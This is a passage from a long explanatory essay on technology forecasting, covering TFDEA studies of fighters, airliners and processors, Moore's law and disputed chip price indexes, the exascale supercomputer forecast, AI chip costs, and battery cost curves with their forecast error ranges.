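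The slow rate makes this worse, because an error in *φ* shifts the date by roughly the percentage error divided by the yearly percentage rate. A 1% error shifts the date by about two months at Inman and colleagues' rate, but by nearly two years at Lee and Lee's.

A missing attribute may not seem important to a forecaster until a product arrives that is good at it. In their review of studies of products that displaced established ones, Lim and Anderson point out that the disruption often came from a measure of performance nobody had considered before.

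### Ties between mixes

Sometimes several mixes give the same *φ* but have different effective dates. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with an invented product due in 2013. It scores 0.6, and past products have improved by 15% a year, so it should take 3.7 years to reach. The forecast is about 2014 if the mix has an effective date of 2010.4, but 2012 if an equally good mix with an effective date of 2008.5 is used.

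This happened to the F-14 and the F-5E in the 1960 test. The F-14's mix could date from as early as 1953 or as late as 1956, and the F-5E's from as early as 1954 or as late as 1956. The test had no rule for choosing, so the result depended on the software. Lim and colleagues ran it on three linear-programming packages and got average errors of 4.01, 3.86 and 3.86 years.

Their repair adds a second step that holds the scores fixed and picks the mix with either the earliest or the latest effective date. All three packages then agree. With the earliest dates, the average error is 3.72 years, as in the 2006 paper. With the latest, the F-14 and the F-5E both move to 1980.02 and the average error rises to 4.43 years. The paired test's p-value then rises from 0.0085 to about 0.07, coincidentally the same as in the 2005 version. The evidence that TFDEA beats regression on fighters therefore depends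 partly on an arbitrary choice about two aircraft.

The earliest dates also worked better for airliners. Lim and colleagues fitted TFDEA to models released up to 2007 and forecast four later ones. The average error was 5.2 years with the earliest dates and 6.3 with the latest. They still decline to recommend either rule in general, which seems right with only two datasets, but they ask researchers to state which one they used.

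The rule with the earliest dates gives 2008 for the Boeing 787-8, two years before the planned date, and 2020 for the Airbus A350-900, seven years after. Both are closer to the planned dates than those from Lamb's regression, the 787's by more than 20 years. But the two models used different attributes. The TFDEA model used range, passenger capacity, fuel efficiency and two measures of speed, and left out the share of composites, which had distorted the regression's forecasts. Its average rate of change was only about 0.2% a year. At that rate, an airliner that is 1% better gets a date more than four and a half years later, so the model's good forecast for the 787 may have been partly luck.

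### Products with no score

Some targets have no score because the linear program has no solution, so the formula gives no date. This happens especially when the shares in the mix must add up to 1. If price is an input, for example, the mix must not cost more than the product in question, and no mix can meet that condition when the product is cheaper than everything before it. *Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* (Lim, 2018) addresses this problem.

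This problem didn't arise for the fighters because they all had the same constant input, but it could easily arise when forecasting cheap AI. In the earlier example of four AI models, the cheapest cost ten cents a task, so a target price of five cents would have no score, however low the skill required. Lim modified the linear program to return a score in such cases and the usual score in all others. He tried it on liquid-crystal displays and judged the new forecasts reasonable. But a forecast for a price below any yet on sale still extrapolates beyond the data, and the modified program can't remove that uncertainty.

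### One rate or several

TFDEA uses a single *γ*, which implies that the whole frontier moves outward at the same speed. The fighters' rates range from 2.6% to 12.4% a year, which makes that doubtful. *Improving Forecast Accuracy by a Segmented Rate of Change in Technology Forecasting* (Lim and Anderson, 2014) estimates a separate rate for each segment of the frontier. A segment may correspond to a family of products, so the forecast for a future long-range airliner, for example, uses the rate at which long-range airliners have improved.

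They tested this on six earlier applications of TFDEA, repeating the hold-out test with later and later cut-off dates. The segmented rates gave more accurate forecasts than the single average. This is better evidence than one split at 1960, because it covers several products and cut-off dates. But the approach needs plenty of data. The 1960 test had only six rates to average, so three segments would have had about two each.

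Other researchers have let the rate change over time. Lim and colleagues mention that Durmusoglu and Dereli fit a cubic curve to the rate, and that Shin combined TFDEA with growth curves. A changing rate makes sense for a technology that is reaching its limits, but a cubic curve can bend sharply beyond the range of the data, which could turn a mild slowdown into a forecast that progress will stop.

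### Mixes that nobody can build

The repairs so far still treat a mix of two products as a fair standard of comparison. An equal mix of P and Q reaches Mach 1.5 with 6,000 pounds on paper, but engineers may not have been able to build such an aircraft in 1956. The mix is feasible if the true limit on what they can build bulges outward, but not if it bends inward. In that case, an all-round product will look less advanced than it is, and its forecast will tend to be too early.

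Yuskevich, Vingerhoeds and Golkar (2018), in *Comparative analysis of two-dimensional data-driven efficient frontier estimation algorithms*, measured this error on simulated products, for which they knew the true frontier. For the trade-off between an airliner's payload and range, where the frontier bulges outward, data envelopment analysis misjudged products' efficiency by an average of 3.7% with 15 products and 2.6% with 30. For the trade-off between power and time when the total work is fixed, where the frontier bends inward, the average error was 12.2% with 15 products and 15.2% with 30. The error grew with more data because the extra products filled in the extremes, which moved the mixes between them further from what was possible.

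A 12% error in the score equals about 1.7 years of progress at the fighters' rate. Yuskevich and colleagues propose a method that lets the frontier curve inward or outward, and its error on the inward curve was 4.1% with 15 products and 2.3% with 30. They tested it with only two attributes, so it can't yet replace the linear program for a target with four.

### Tanks and later uses

Cho and Anderson (2017), in *Forecasting MBT Technologies Using DEA and LR*, extended the comparison with regression to main battle tanks, using both TFDEA and multiple linear regression to predict the year of development of tanks from 1941 to 1994. Before forecasting, they ran statistical tests to decide which attributes were reliable measures, and much of their study concerns that choice. The tanks are a useful addition because they span half a century, but the study offers more guidance on setting up a TFDEA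 model than evidence about which method predicts better.

Lim and colleagues also cite a dissertation by Cole, who used battery technology to compare TFDEA with a flat regression surface and with a growth model of the kind Danner proposed. Cole found that TFDEA's forecasts were less biased than the other two methods' forecasts. This fits the 1960 test, where TFDEA's errors fell on both sides of the true dates, while nearly all of the regression's errors fell on one side.

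Researchers still apply the method to new products, as in *Evaluating and Predicting Technology Development in Smartwatches Using TFDEA* (Ghasemi and Ghiasi, 2025). Consumer electronics suit it better than fighters do in one way, because manufacturers release many models every year and a forecaster can check a predicted date within months.

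## Chips and supercomputers, 1965 to 2026: one law and many attributes

The best argument for following a single number comes from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the pace to a doubling every two years. His prediction became known as Moore's law and held for decades. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) reports that the area of a chip component shrank about 400,000-fold between 1969 and 2014, which is a halving every 2.4 years.

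The 1975 correction was large, though. At the original pace, chips would have had about a thousand times as many components by 1985 as in 1975, while the revised pace would have delayed that until 1995. Even with such a regular trend, an error in the rate could make a forecast wrong by ten years.

### Why one number was enough

Chipmakers advance in steps called technology nodes. Each node traditionally cut the smallest dimension on a chip by 30%, which halved the area of each component. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, writes the effect on cost as an identity:

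cost per transistor = (processing cost ÷ area of working silicon) × (area ÷ transistor)

The cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed roughly the same over long periods because chipmakers kept moving to larger wafers. Until the mid-1990s they introduced a new node about every three years, so the cost of a transistor should have fallen by about 21% a year. They then introduced one every two years until 2014, which implies a fall of almost 30% a year.

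Speed and power use improved as well. In theory, a transistor 30% shorter could switch about 40% faster and use half the power. A forecast of density was therefore also a rough forecast of price, speed and power use. Forecasters did not need to model a frontier, because buyers did not have to give up one attribute to get another.

The industry also planned around Moore's law, because makers of lenses, materials and design software all had to be ready for each new node at the same time. In the early 1990s the American research consortium SEMATECH sponsored a shared roadmap to speed up the introduction of new nodes, and an international roadmap followed. Flamm concludes that this coordination apparently did speed up new nodes for more than a decade. Moore's law was therefore partly a schedule, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about trends that no industry has agreed to meet.

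### The power limit of 2004

The attributes came apart around 2004. Kogge (2014), in *Reading the Tea-Leaves*, a lecture on the design of supercomputers, explains why with the formula for the power that a circuit uses:

power = *αC* × *F* × *V*²

*αC* is the capacitance switched in each clock cycle, *F* is the clock rate and *V* is the voltage. Suppose a new node shrinks every dimension by a factor of *S*, usually about 1.4. Each circuit's capacitance falls by a factor of *S* and its clock can run *S* times faster, so the two changes cancel out in the circuit's power. But *S*² times as many circuits fit on the chip, so its total power is proportional to *S*²*V*².

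If the voltage also falls by a factor of *S*, the chip's power stays the same. Around 2004 the voltage stopped falling. Since *S*² is about 2, a chip that used all its circuits at the full clock rate would have needed twice the power at each new node, and chips had already reached the limit of inexpensive cooling. Chipmakers stopped raising the clock rate, and for years afterwards Intel's fastest processors ran at no more than 4 gigahertz.

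*Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) points out that transistor counts kept rising at the usual rate. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Extra cores help only if software can divide its work among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, eight cores make it about 4.7 times faster, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster.

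Flamm measured the slowdown on the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of programs for testing processors. Intel's desktop chips improved by about 58% a year on integer programs from 1995 to 2000, by 33% a year from 2000 to 2004, and by 17% a year from 2005 to 2016. A tenfold improvement takes five years at the first rate and nearly 15 at the last. A forecaster who extended the trend in transistor counts in 2000 would have been right about transistors for at least another decade, but could have been wrong by ten years about when a program would run ten times faster.

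Supercomputers show the same split. The TOP500 list ranks them by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. Kogge found that scores at the top of the list grew by 88% a year, with no visible break in 2004. But clock rates and the memory available to each core had levelled off, and builders were adding cores faster to compensate. Memory relative to speed fell by more than a quarter each year. Top machines reached about 80% of their theoretical speed on the TOP500 test, but Tianhe-2, then the fastest in the world, reached only 1–3% on a newer test that uses memory more heavily. Kogge thought the ranking was becoming less relevant to real problems.

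The cost per transistor was the next to fall behind the trend, at least for some buyers. Around 2012, Nvidia, AMD and other companies that design chips but pay others to make them complained that their costs were falling more slowly or not at all. One reason was the price of the masks used to print a circuit onto silicon. A set cost $450,000–700,000 in 2001, but an estimated $10–18 million for the node that Intel reached in 2014. Intel could spread that cost over hundreds of millions of processors, but a company with a small order could not. Many small buyers stayed with older nodes and could not get transistors at the world's lowest cost.

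### Measuring the price of constant quality

Once attributes stop moving together, it is harder to measure how fast a product is getting cheaper. The traditional approach, a matched-model index, follows the price of each product from one period to the next. Suppose a chip costs $300 this year and next year, and a new chip twice as fast comes out next year, also at $300. The index shows no change because the only chip on sale in both years has kept its price, even though a buyer can now get twice the speed for the same money.

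A hedonic price index tries to capture that gain by regressing price on attributes. Byrne and colleagues use pairs of adjacent years and the equation

ln *P* = *a* + Σ *bₖXₖ* + *δD*

*P* is the price of a chip, the *X* terms are its attributes, and *D* is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient *δ* gives the change in price for a chip whose attributes stay the same. The estimate of *δ* for 2009–10 is −0.438. Since e to the power −0.438 is about 0.65, the price of such a chip fell by about 35%.

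A hedonic equation uses attributes and the date to explain a price, unlike RAND's engine equations, which used attributes to explain the date. It can therefore measure price at fixed skill directly. But the result depends on which attributes count as quality, and that choice has led to a long dispute about Intel's processors.

### A fall of 42% a year, or of almost nothing

The official US producer price index shows processor prices falling by 6% a year in 2009–13, while Byrne and colleagues put the fall at 42% a year. They calculated several indexes from the same list of Intel's prices, so comparing those indexes can show where the gap comes from. The table gives the average fall per year.

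| How the index measures quality | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score, prices from a chip's first year | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical characteristics, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |
| Technical characteristics, all prices | 41% | 25% | 12% |
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |

Until 2004, the method used to build the price index made little difference. Intel cut the list price of every chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, so even a matched-model index recorded the decline in prices. By 2010–12, Intel made such cuts for only about a fifth of new chips. Byrne and colleagues replicated the official index by applying a matched-model calculation to Intel's list prices, and they argue that such an index misses most of the improvement once list prices stop changing.

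They use only each chip's first four quarters of prices because they suspect that later list prices are unreliable. Intel may have been giving large customers unpublished discounts on older chips. If it wasn't, few people would have bought those chips at full price, and an index with no sales figures gives those prices too much weight. Including all prices lowers the 42% to 27%.

The choice of quality measure makes a bigger difference. Replacing the SPEC score with clock speed, number of cores, power and other technical characteristics lowers the estimate from 42% to 14%. By these measures, chips barely improved after 2004, although SPEC scores kept rising. Byrne and colleagues think it much more likely that the characteristics failed to capture real improvement than that SPEC, the industry's standard benchmark, showed improvement that hadn't happened.

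Flamm also starts from Intel's list prices but uses all desktop processors, all their prices and a longer list of characteristics. In his preferred index, prices fell about 50% a year between late 2001 and early 2004, but only 13% a year from January 2009 to November 2010 and 3.5% a year from then until July 2014. He objects that a benchmark score leaves out characteristics that affect what a chip costs to make. In a simulated market where the price truly fell by $10, a regression on speed alone estimated a fall of $75.

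The simulation shows that such a bias is possible but doesn't measure its size for real chips. Flamm has better evidence from a replication by Sawyer and So, who also used first-year prices. When they added technical characteristics to the SPEC score, the estimated fall became much smaller, and statistical tests strongly favoured keeping the extra characteristics. They also found that sales of Intel's chips usually peak after the first year, which weakens the case for using only first-year prices. Byrne and colleagues had tried a similar combination and found the results hard to interpret, with the SPEC score having a significant positive effect in slightly less than half of their regressions.

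Flamm tested for hidden discounts by comparing list and retail prices for 163 processors, and found no change in their relationship after 2006. Byrne and colleagues reply that this reveals little about what large computer makers pay, because they may get discounts that don't appear in retail prices. They cite a report that Intel paid Dell $4.3 billion in rebates between 2003 and 2007.

Flamm's index also has a weakness. He compares adjacent months and gives each family of chip designs its own constant in the regression. When a new family goes on sale, that constant absorbs most of any extra value the family offers, so the index mostly follows prices within existing families, which Intel had largely stopped changing. It isn't surprising, then, that his hedonic index stays close to his matched-model one.

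The SPEC index comes closer to measuring what matters to a buyer who wants a given level of performance. Its average fall of 42% a year depends heavily on one exceptional year, since the yearly coefficients imply falls of about 35%, 64%, 36% and 22%, with the slowest in the last year. The regressions also imply that a chip twice as fast cost about six times as much, so the 42% applies to a single chip of fixed speed, which would have carried a steep premium a few years earlier. A buyer who could spread the work over several slower chips would never have paid that premium.

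For this second buyer, a rough calculation gives a smaller fall in the price of a unit of performance, about 30% a year. Byrne and colleagues report that the average list price of new chips fell by 11% a year over 2000–13, and that performance on a SPEC test suited to several cores rose by 29% a year over 2004–13. The 30% figure may still be somewhat high, because the average price covers only chips with SPEC scores. Chips without scores were cheaper to begin with, and their average launch price fell much less.

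Cost data are also hard to use. In 2012 Intel showed investors that its cost per transistor had fallen by about 30% a year in the early 2000s and by 18% a year more recently. In 2015 it revised the earlier rates down to between 12% and 18% and gave 19% for its newest node, so the decline now appeared to be speeding up rather than slowing down. Flamm suspects that Intel had switched from the density of real chips to a theoretical measure. He also calculates that Intel's projection for the following node implied a fall of 21% a year if the node arrived in 2017, but less than 10% a year given its actual arrival in late 2019.

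Memory chips are simpler to compare because buyers mostly pay for the number of bits. The Bank of Korea's export price index for the main type of computer memory fell by 38% a year between 2005 and 2011, then rose by about 2% a year until 2016. The decline in chip prices did slow, even if Flamm's index overstates the slowdown for Intel's processors.

### TFDEA on processors

Researchers had begun to apply data envelopment analysis to chips before the clock rate stalled. In *Further Examination of Moore's Law with Data Envelopment Analysis*, Anderson, Färe and colleagues (2002) objected that the number of transistors describes only one aspect of a processor. They proposed measuring progress with a set of attributes and revised TFDEA to do this. The new version no longer assumed that every chip was on the frontier at release, and it measured elapsed time from a weighted average of release dates,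 as the later study of fighters did. The paper's abstract describes these changes but reports no test on later chips.

A second attempt, *Forecasting Microprocessor Technology in the Multicore Era Using TFDEA* (Durairajan, Prado and colleagues, 2013), included processors with several cores and combined benchmark scores with manufacturers' specifications. Rahimi, a member of the team, reports the result in a student project, *Is Application dependent forecasting of microprocessors possible?* (2013). The team estimated from 192 processors released over 15 years that the frontier moved by about 24.4% a year.

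Rahimi reports tests of this model on later chips, using forecasts from successive cut-off years. The data start in 1998, and the last test chips date from 2012.

| Data up to | Estimated rate of change per year | Average date error on later chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 46.6% | 0.55 years |
| 2009 | 32.2% | 0.46 years |
| 2010 | 23.0% | 0.86 years |
| 2011 | 21.9% | 1.48 years |

The errors are much smaller than for fighters, but the forecasts also cover shorter periods. When the data ended in 2008, all the test chips came out within about four years. Guessing the middle of that period for every chip would have missed by about a year on average if the releases were evenly spread, and TFDEA did better. When the data ended in 2011, however, the remaining test chips all came out in 2012. Guessing 2012 for every chip would have been within 12 months each time, while TFDEA missed by almost 18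 months on average.

The rate is less stable than the dates suggest. At 46.6% a year, the frontier takes six years to move tenfold, and at the final estimate of 24.4%, it takes ten and a half. Four more years of data changed short forecasts little but long forecasts a great deal.

The choice of attributes also limits what the rate can predict. The model uses clock rate, cores, power, transistors and chip area as inputs, and a benchmark score adjusted for the number of cores as the output. It therefore rates a chip that gains speed by adding transistors below one that gains speed by making better use of the same number. Price is not an input, so the model cannot predict when a processor that is both fast and cheap will appear.

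### When would a computer reach an exaflop?

Supercomputers provide a longer test, including a forecast that can now be checked. An exascale computer performs at least a billion billion (10¹⁸) arithmetic operations a second, or one exaflop. In 2008 a study for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, warned that existing trends would not produce one within five to ten years, mainly because it would need too much power.

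Many people still expected an exascale system by about 2020. In Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale* (2011), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, predicted one between 2018 and 2020. JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing*, a study for the US energy department by a group of scientists who advise the government, considered what would happen if a planned exascale programme failed in "the 2020 time frame".

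Dally identified power as the obstacle to an exaflop machine. A conventional machine of 2011 needed about 5 megawatts to reach a thousandth of an exaflop, so a full exaflop would have needed 5 gigawatts. He expected better chips to improve efficiency about fourfold by the time such a machine was built, which would reduce the requirement to 1.25 gigawatts. Many in the field regarded 50 megawatts as the practical limit, so designers had to cut power by another factor of 25.

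Extrapolating the trend in TOP500 scores gave a similar date to Dally's. Tianhe-2 had reached 33.9 petaflops in June 2013, about a thirtieth of an exaflop. At the 88% annual growth that Kogge measured, scores would reach a full exaflop in a little under five and a half years, in late 2018.

Lim, Anderson and Shott (2014), in *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development*, used TFDEA and forecast a later date. They accounted for the better energy efficiency and far more parallel processing that an exascale machine would need, as well as more speed. They compared three designs and concluded that two could reach exascale between early 2021 and late 2022. The hybrid design combines ordinary processors with accelerators such as graphics chips, and the other uses chips with very many simple cores.

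Frontier, a hybrid machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first exascale machine on the TOP500 list in May 2022, running at 1.102 exaflops and using 21.1 megawatts. Lim and colleagues had forecast the right period and one of the right designs more than seven years earlier. The date extrapolated from the trend was about three and a half years too early, and the window Dally predicted ended more than a year too early.

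Two Chinese machines had reportedly passed an exaflop in 2021, but their operators did not submit them to the list. 2021 would also fall within the TFDEA window and would make the other forecasts slightly less wrong. With either date, this is a better result for a frontier forecast than the fighter test, because the researchers published the forecast in advance and could not have adjusted it to fit the outcome.

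It is still a single success. The window was almost two years wide, and the date depended on both the technology and when governments chose to pay for such a machine. The result does fit the explanation that power, which the TOP500 score leaves out, was limiting the machines' performance. Between Tianhe-2 and Frontier, the top score grew by about 48% a year instead of 88%.

Experts who worried about power were right that it mattered, but they generally overestimated how much an exascale machine would need. Kogge notes that the DARPA study's design called for 67 megawatts, and that counting all the energy used to move data to and from memory could raise this to about 500 megawatts. He also compared machines with a goal of 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and judged that hybrids might reach it. Frontier needed about 19 picojoules per operation on the TOP500 test. That test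 moves relatively little data to and from memory, so the result doesn't refute his larger estimate for programs that move much more.

### Performance per dollar of AI chips

Most AI models run on graphics processors and similar accelerators, so the price of using a model depends partly on the price of these chips. The chips improve unevenly. Flamm notes that Nvidia and AMD skipped one manufacturing node because of its cost, and that after moving to a new node in 2011 they didn't adopt another until 2016.

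In 2023 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, at a fixed numerical precision, the performance per dollar of graphics processors used for machine learning had been doubling about every 2.1 years. That is a gain of 39% a year, or a fall of about 28% a year in the price of a given amount of computing, which is close to the rough estimate of 30% for Intel's processors. Switching to less precise numbers, which works for many AI models, can add another large gain, but a developer can make each switch only once.

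If computing per dollar grows 39% a year, a task that needs a fixed amount of computing becomes ten times cheaper in about seven years. On a logarithmic scale, that improvement would account for between a seventh and a fifth of the five- to tenfold yearly price decline that Gundlach and colleagues measured for language models. A forecaster who tracked only hardware would therefore expect AI skills to become cheap years later than they do.

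## Batteries, 1991 to 2026: cost curves and the size of forecast errors

Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991, and researchers, banks and energy agencies have forecast their price for much of the time since. Nearly all of these forecasts follow a single number, the price per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity, which makes them more like a benchmark trend than a frontier forecast. Researchers have also tested the same cost curves on dozens of other products and worked out how large the forecast errors should be, which had not been done for the engine and fighter forecasts.

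### Sixteen years of falling prices, with two exceptions

The research firm BloombergNEF has tracked the price of battery packs since 2010. McKerracher, its head of clean transport, reports that the price fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, or about 16% a year. According to Good Judgment Open, the Mack Institute, which uses a different method, also found that prices fell 16% a year for 2007–19.

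The average pack price rose 5% in 2026, to $117 per kWh, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). The survey adjusts old prices for inflation, so the 2025 figure is now $111. Packs are still 92% cheaper than in 2010, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), and the average fall since then is now about 15% a year.

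Prices had risen only once before, in 2022, when raw materials became expensive. This time they rose because of demand for stationary storage, more expensive materials, new Chinese taxes and American tariffs. The price of packs for stationary storage rose by 23% to $89, while the price of packs for electric cars rose by only 2% to $104.

BloombergNEF had expected a fall to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025), because China had too many factories and the industry was switching to cheaper lithium iron phosphate cells. The actual price was about $114 in the same dollars, so the forecast was 8% too low. Chinese demand for storage had exceeded expectations and made those cells scarce. Still, extending the 16% trend by a year would have given $91, which is 20% too low. For this one-year forecast, the analysts' knowledge of current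 market conditions was more useful than the long trend.

Evelina Stoikou, who runs BloombergNEF's research on battery supply, told Kothari in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that shortages and policy changes can move prices in the near term but typically don't alter their path over five or ten years. That may be right for batteries, but tests on other products suggest that shocks do accumulate for most technologies.

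The average also combines very different regional prices. Chinese buyers paid $88 in 2026 and North American buyers paid $145. If prices fell by 15% a year everywhere, North American prices would reach China's 2026 level in about three years.

### Two curves and 62 technologies

Forecasters mostly use one of two curves. Under the general form of Moore's law, price falls by the same percentage every year:

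*p* = *p*₀ exp(*μt*)

Here *p*₀ is the starting price, *t* is the time in years and *μ* is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price, which is negative when the price is falling. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, price depends on *x*, the total number of units ever made:

*p* = *a* / *x*ʷ

Each doubling of *x* then cuts the price by the same share, 1 − 1/2ʷ, which forecasters call the learning rate. If *w* is 0.32, the learning rate is 20%, and three doublings cut the price roughly in half. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. If Wright's law is true, a government that wants cheaper batteries can make prices fall faster by buying more, whereas if Moore's law is true, it can only wait.

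The two curves are hard to tell apart in practice. If total output grows at a steady rate *g*, then *x* = *x*₀ exp(*gt*), and substituting this into the first curve gives the second, with *w* = −*μ*/*g*. Sahal first made this point, and Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested it on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of *w* were close to −*μ*/*g*.

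Nagy and colleagues also compared six laws as forecasting tools, running a hold-out test of each from every possible cut-off year. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law, which uses annual output, did worse over short periods, and a law combining annual and cumulative output did worse over long ones. Nordhaus's law, which combines time and cumulative output, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the statistical comparison. Adding a one-year delay to Wright's law made little difference. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so a forecaster gains little from choosing carefully between laws.

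Wright's narrow lead is also less useful than it seems, because his law gives the price at a certain level of output, and anyone who needs a date has to forecast output as well. Averaging the two curves would not help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one has a large error, the other usually has a similar error in the same direction.

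*Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020) estimates that the price of lithium-ion cells fell by 13% a year between 1992 and 2016, with a learning rate of 20%. Earlier studies had reported declines of 8.8% to 29% a year and learning rates of 14% to 30%. Their results differed partly because only some adjusted for inflation, and some compared the price of one shape of cell with the output of all shapes. The choice of years mattered even more. Ziegler and Trancik could reproduce nearly all the published learning rates from their own data by changing the start and end dates.

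Ziegler and Trancik extended the price series from the earlier studies and got dates between 2009 and 2027 for a cell price of $75, depending on the series. The average pack still cost $1,474 in 2010, so the earliest date was far too early. Cells for electric cars averaged $78 in 2026, which is less than $75 in the 2018 dollars that Ziegler and Trancik used. The most accurate forecasts therefore came from the series in which prices fell most slowly.

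### Experts against curves

Zeier, Leker and colleagues found 53 studies that forecast battery costs, with widely varying results. The studies used four methods: learning curves, projections based on other publications, detailed models of manufacturing cost, and expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists how likely various outcomes are.

*Battery technology for electric and hybrid vehicles* (2010) is an expert elicitation. On average, the experts gave a 66% chance of a battery costing less than $200 per kilowatt-hour if the US government spent $150 million a year on research, and a 20% chance of one costing $90 or less. The average pack price is now far below $200 and fairly close to $90, even before adjusting for 16 years of inflation.

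Forecasts for electric trucks look more pessimistic still. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts that together imply a pack price of about $100 in 2050, but notes that prices had already fallen to that level in 2024. The comparison is a little harsh on the experts, since truck batteries cost more than average. Kothari reports that packs for buses and commercial vehicles cost $107 in China in 2026, but $207 elsewhere.

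The same paper recommends Wright's law instead, with a learning rate of 28%, and gets $27 for 2050. The curve fits past prices almost perfectly, but Nordhaus's law also fitted them well. The forecast also depends heavily on output, which has grown by 60% a year. If that rate continued, the curve would take pack prices from $115 to $27 in less than seven years, after four or five doublings of total output, and to about 35 cents by 2050. The forecast must therefore assume that growth slows sharply, and an error about when it slows could easily matter more than an error in the learning rate.

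*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) more systematically checks expert and cost-curve forecasts for six energy technologies, made up to ten years in advance, against actual costs in 2019. The cost curves' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The curves' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies.

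But the curves and the experts were both too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think government policies and market changes probably sped up progress across the energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, and a different decade might have favoured the experts. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, also warns against concluding that curves generally beat experts.

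Way and colleagues (2022) used probabilistic forecasts to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels, and concluded that a fast transition would probably save trillions of dollars. A planner with higher cost estimates might have rejected the transition and missed those savings. According to *Clean technology cost projections*, many of the projections in use are still too pessimistic about solar panels and batteries.

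### How quickly the range widens

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a range for such forecasts from a simple model, which treats the logarithm of the price as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by *μ* plus a random shock with standard deviation *σ*. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises this year's price by 10%, the forecast for every later year also rises by 10%.

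Call the logarithm of the price *y*. After *τ* more years, it will be

*y*(*t* + *τ*) = *y*(*t*) + *μτ* + the sum of the next *τ* shocks

The forecaster doesn't know *μ*, so estimates it as the average of the last *m* yearly changes, which requires *m* + 1 years of prices. This estimate, *μ̂*, equals *μ* plus the average of *m* past shocks. The forecast is *y*(*t*) + *μ̂τ*, so the error is

error = *τ*(*μ* − *μ̂*) + the sum of the next *τ* shocks

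The shocks are independent, so the variances of the next *τ* shocks add up to *σ*²*τ*. The average of *m* past shocks has a variance of *σ*²/*m*, and multiplying the average by *τ* multiplies its variance by *τ*². Past and future shocks are also independent of each other, so the variance of the whole error is

*σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* term inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and no amount of past data will reduce it. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from errors in estimating the trend, and it becomes the larger of the two when the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

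For battery packs, *μ* has been about −0.16 since 2010. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. Their fitted line, *σ* = 0.02 − 0.76*μ*, gives a *σ* of about 0.14 for batteries. Continuing the trend from $117 gives a central forecast of $53 for 2031. With 16 yearly changes in the data, the standard error of the forecast's logarithm is 0.14 × √(5 + 25/16), or 0.36. The actual price should have a 95% chance of falling between $26 and $106, about half to twice the central forecast.

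The next table shows the same calculation for shorter records. Each figure is a factor, and there is again a 95% probability that the price will end up within that factor of the central forecast, above or below.

| Yearly changes in the data | 1 year ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 8.4 |

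A short record of past prices hardly affects a forecast of next year's price. But if a forecaster has only two yearly price changes to work from, the top of the forecast range for ten years ahead is 70 times the bottom, which is too wide to be of much use.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they take *σ* as known. A forecaster who has to estimate it from the same few prices will often get it badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond show that the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated *σ*², is then larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). This factor is 2 with five yearly changes and has no finite value with three or fewer. A forecaster with so few changes has to use *σ* from other technologies and hope that the new one is no more erratic.

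The latest battery prices show how unstable a forecast from a short record can be. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) reports that pack prices fell 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. A forecaster using only those two changes would have estimated a decline of 14% a year and expected the price to halve in four and a half years. Prices then rose 5% in 2026. The same method applied to the 2025 and 2026 changes gives a decline of less than 2% a year and a halving time of 40 years or more. If the forecaster uses all the prices since 2010, the 2026 rise lengthens the halving time only from 4.0 to 4.3 years.

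Farmer and Lafond tested their model on 53 technologies by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past data. Each forecast used five yearly changes and looked up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time about as fast as the model predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that shocks are correlated from year to year, so one slow year tends to follow another. The model fits well if 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. They chose that percentage to match the size of the errors, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks, although the same percentage had to fit all 20 time horizons.

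This correction widens the range for the cost of battery packs in 2031 to between $21 and $132. It also implies about a 4% chance that packs will cost more in 2031 than in 2026.

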